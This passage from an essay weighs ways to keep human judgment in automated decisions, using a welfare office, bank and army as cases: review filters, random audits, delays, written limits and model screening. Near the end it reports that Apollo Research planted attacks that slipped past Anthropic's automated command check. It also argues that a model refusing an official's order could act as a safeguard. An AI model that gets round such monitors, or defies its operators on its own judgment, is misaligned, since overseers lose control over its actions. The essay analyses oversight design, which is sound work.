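Another objection is that some people are still in control if the software does what its owners want. That may well be right, and the problem would then be concentrated power. The difference matters little to the town whose payments stopped, because the minister got his way more easily in either case.

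Officials' discretion to refuse has protected some people from bad orders and kept others from their rights. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused on religious grounds to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples, who had just won the right to marry; software would have issued them. Over a century of ordinary administration, it isn't obvious whether such discretion has done more good than harm. The case for keeping it is strongest for orders that would be catastrophic, because stopping one of them may justify tolerating a hundred petty obstructions.

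Competitive pressure is also much stronger in some fields than in others. Spending three dollars on review won't bankrupt a lender, and a county welfare office has no rivals to lose customers to. But an army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. So the argument is more worrying for armies and financial trading than for most of the decisions that moral overrides have traditionally covered, where a legislature can pay for the reviewers.

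### Sending people the right cases

In the workload example, a filter raised the number of catches from 6 to 48 without extra staff. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something similar for AI agents. Since people can't approve every action in a long chain, they should decide at set points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Developers can relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable.

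It is hard to know which cases to flag for human review. The usual method is to flag predictions with low confidence, which works for factual overrides but is nearly useless for moral ones. It would miss Tomas's case, because the welfare software's records leave no doubt that he missed two appointments. A filter for moral exceptions would have to look for other signs, such as a letter of explanation, a child in the household or an unusually severe result. Giving an agent more autonomy as its record improves has the same weakness if the record covers only accuracy, because a system can predict perfectly for years without accounting for circumstances like Tomas's.

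People still make the final decision on flagged cases and, if they are careful, on what the filter looks for. Reviewers also have an easier job, since one flagged case in 13 is objectionable instead of one in 100. But 40 objectionable recommendations a day go through unread, and the office cannot find out what they have in common.

An organization could find out what its filter misses by having reviewers check some unflagged cases. If they spend 100 of their 800 daily slots on these, they catch six fewer errors a day among the flagged cases and find one that the filter missed about every three days. The trade may still be worthwhile if the missed cases reveal something the filter should have been looking for.

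### Auditing samples

An audit uses a sample to learn about the whole system, and random samples are much better suited to this than to correcting individual cases. Suppose a quarter of the 100 objectionable recommendations each day involve people who were in the hospital. Over 20 working days, the ten reviewers catch about 128 objectionable recommendations in their random sample, about 32 of them involving hospital stays. Someone will notice the pattern, and if the office then changes the rule, it prevents 25 bad decisions a day. That is about four times as many as the reviewers were catching one by one, and the benefit grows with the number of cases.

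The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Nicholson Price to have developers test medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, who are often overextended, and to have experts spot-check random samples once it is in use. The proposal makes some sense because clinicians don't reliably distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33 to 48 percent of cases, and *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes evidence that physicians often dismiss correct advice.

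No test can settle whether a recommendation was morally wrong, so the welfare office should have two auditors read each case separately and treat their disagreements as information.

Audits let people exercise a lot of judgment about rules but almost no mercy in individual cases. They come too late for the people whose cases are sampled unless the office reopens those cases. They also miss rare injustices. If a certain kind of exception comes up once a month, an audit of 8 percent of cases will probably take about a year to find one.

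### Delaying what can't be undone

An office can let software act at once on decisions that are easy to reverse and delay the others. If the welfare office sends Tomas a letter and waits two weeks before stopping his payments, he can explain about the kidney. The delay lets the office use the judgment of someone who knows the case far better than any reviewer, and it creates no extra work for staff unless he replies.

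It works less well for people who don't open their mail, can't write a persuasive letter or don't know that their reason would count, and these are often the people welfare offices exist to help. Deciding what is reversible also takes some thought. The office can repay a month's benefits, but that won't get Tomas his apartment back if his landlord has evicted him in the meantime.

When the affected person can't respond to a decision, someone else has to use the delay to review it. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily recommendations are hard to reverse. The ten reviewers could spend more than nine minutes on each of these, which is a good arrangement. At ten times the volume, they would have less than a minute for each, cases would pile up, and managers would press reviewers to clear them. Some decisions can't wait at all. A child protection office that delayed every removal by two weeks would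 leave some children in serious danger.

### Writing moral limits into rules

Anthropic's automated check should never approve certain actions, which the company calls hard denies, such as sending a user's secret data to an outside address. A user who wants to do this has to turn off the automatic mode or run the command herself. A welfare office could likewise forbid its software to stop payments to anyone in the hospital. Fatigue doesn't affect such a rule, so it applies equally reliably however many cases the software handles.

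The public may be fairly comfortable with AI enforcing moral rules. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from upholding a moral rule that people have already agreed on. Across five studies, consumers rated AI more favorably than human agents at upholding rules, apparently because they thought it had no ulterior motives. This is consistent with the earlier finding that people dislike machines making moral decisions. However, the studies measured consumers' approval, not how well AI systems enforce rules.

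Human judgment shifts to the people who write the limits, and they exercise it once, in advance. This works well for constraints. For example, a bank could easily have its software check for written promises, which would make Carla's override unnecessary. It works less well for Ben's concern, because how much Dana's job should count depends on the rest of her situation. A list of limits also can't include cases that nobody has thought of, as Aristotle pointed out about laws.

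A written limit can also be a bad one. According to +972's sources, the Israeli army decided in advance that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single junior militant. The army denies this. If the sources are right, the army made one moral judgment and applied it to many strikes, and some officers might have refused if they had had to weigh the deaths each time. A written limit at least gives outsiders something specific to condemn, if they can see it.

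### Letting models screen or refuse

A language model can read all 10,000 cases, including the letters. Suppose it flagged objectionable recommendations at the same rate as Anthropic's check flagged dangerous commands, and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the other cases. It would flag 89 objectionable recommendations and 198 sound ones. Four of the ten reviewers could read all of these carefully, and they would catch 71 of the 100 objectionable recommendations, far more than the same staff could catch with any other method.

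A command that deletes a database is much easier to recognize than an injustice, though. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. It attributes the models' rapid progress in coding and mathematics partly to training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and moral questions rarely have such answers. Current models would probably recognize Tomas's case easily. It is less clear that they would notice the fortieth kind of exception, or leave alone a recommendation that looks harsh but is fair.

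If the screening model resembles the one that made the recommendation, the two may also miss the same errors. An office could reduce this risk by using models from different developers and sending people the cases where the models disagree. People can also fool a screener. In one test, the AI safety company Apollo Research planted attacks designed to get past Anthropic's check, which still missed 7 percent of them after being strengthened.

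At 100,000 recommendations a day, the model would flag 2,870, and ten reviewers would have less than two minutes for each. The office would then be tempted to let the model override recommendations without human review. People would still decide what kinds of recommendations the model should override and audit a sample of its decisions, but nobody would have considered the individual case.

A model could also refuse to carry out an order, as a clerk might. If it had a 90 percent chance of refusing the minister's order to cut off the town, it would be a stronger safeguard than the hundred clerks. But whoever controls the model can retrain it or switch to another one, whereas the minister can't retrain a hundred clerks overnight. The model also won't call a journalist unless someone has given it the means and permission. Its refusal would restrain the minister only if the law kept him from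 replacing the model by himself, for instance by requiring a court or an independent agency to approve and publish any change.
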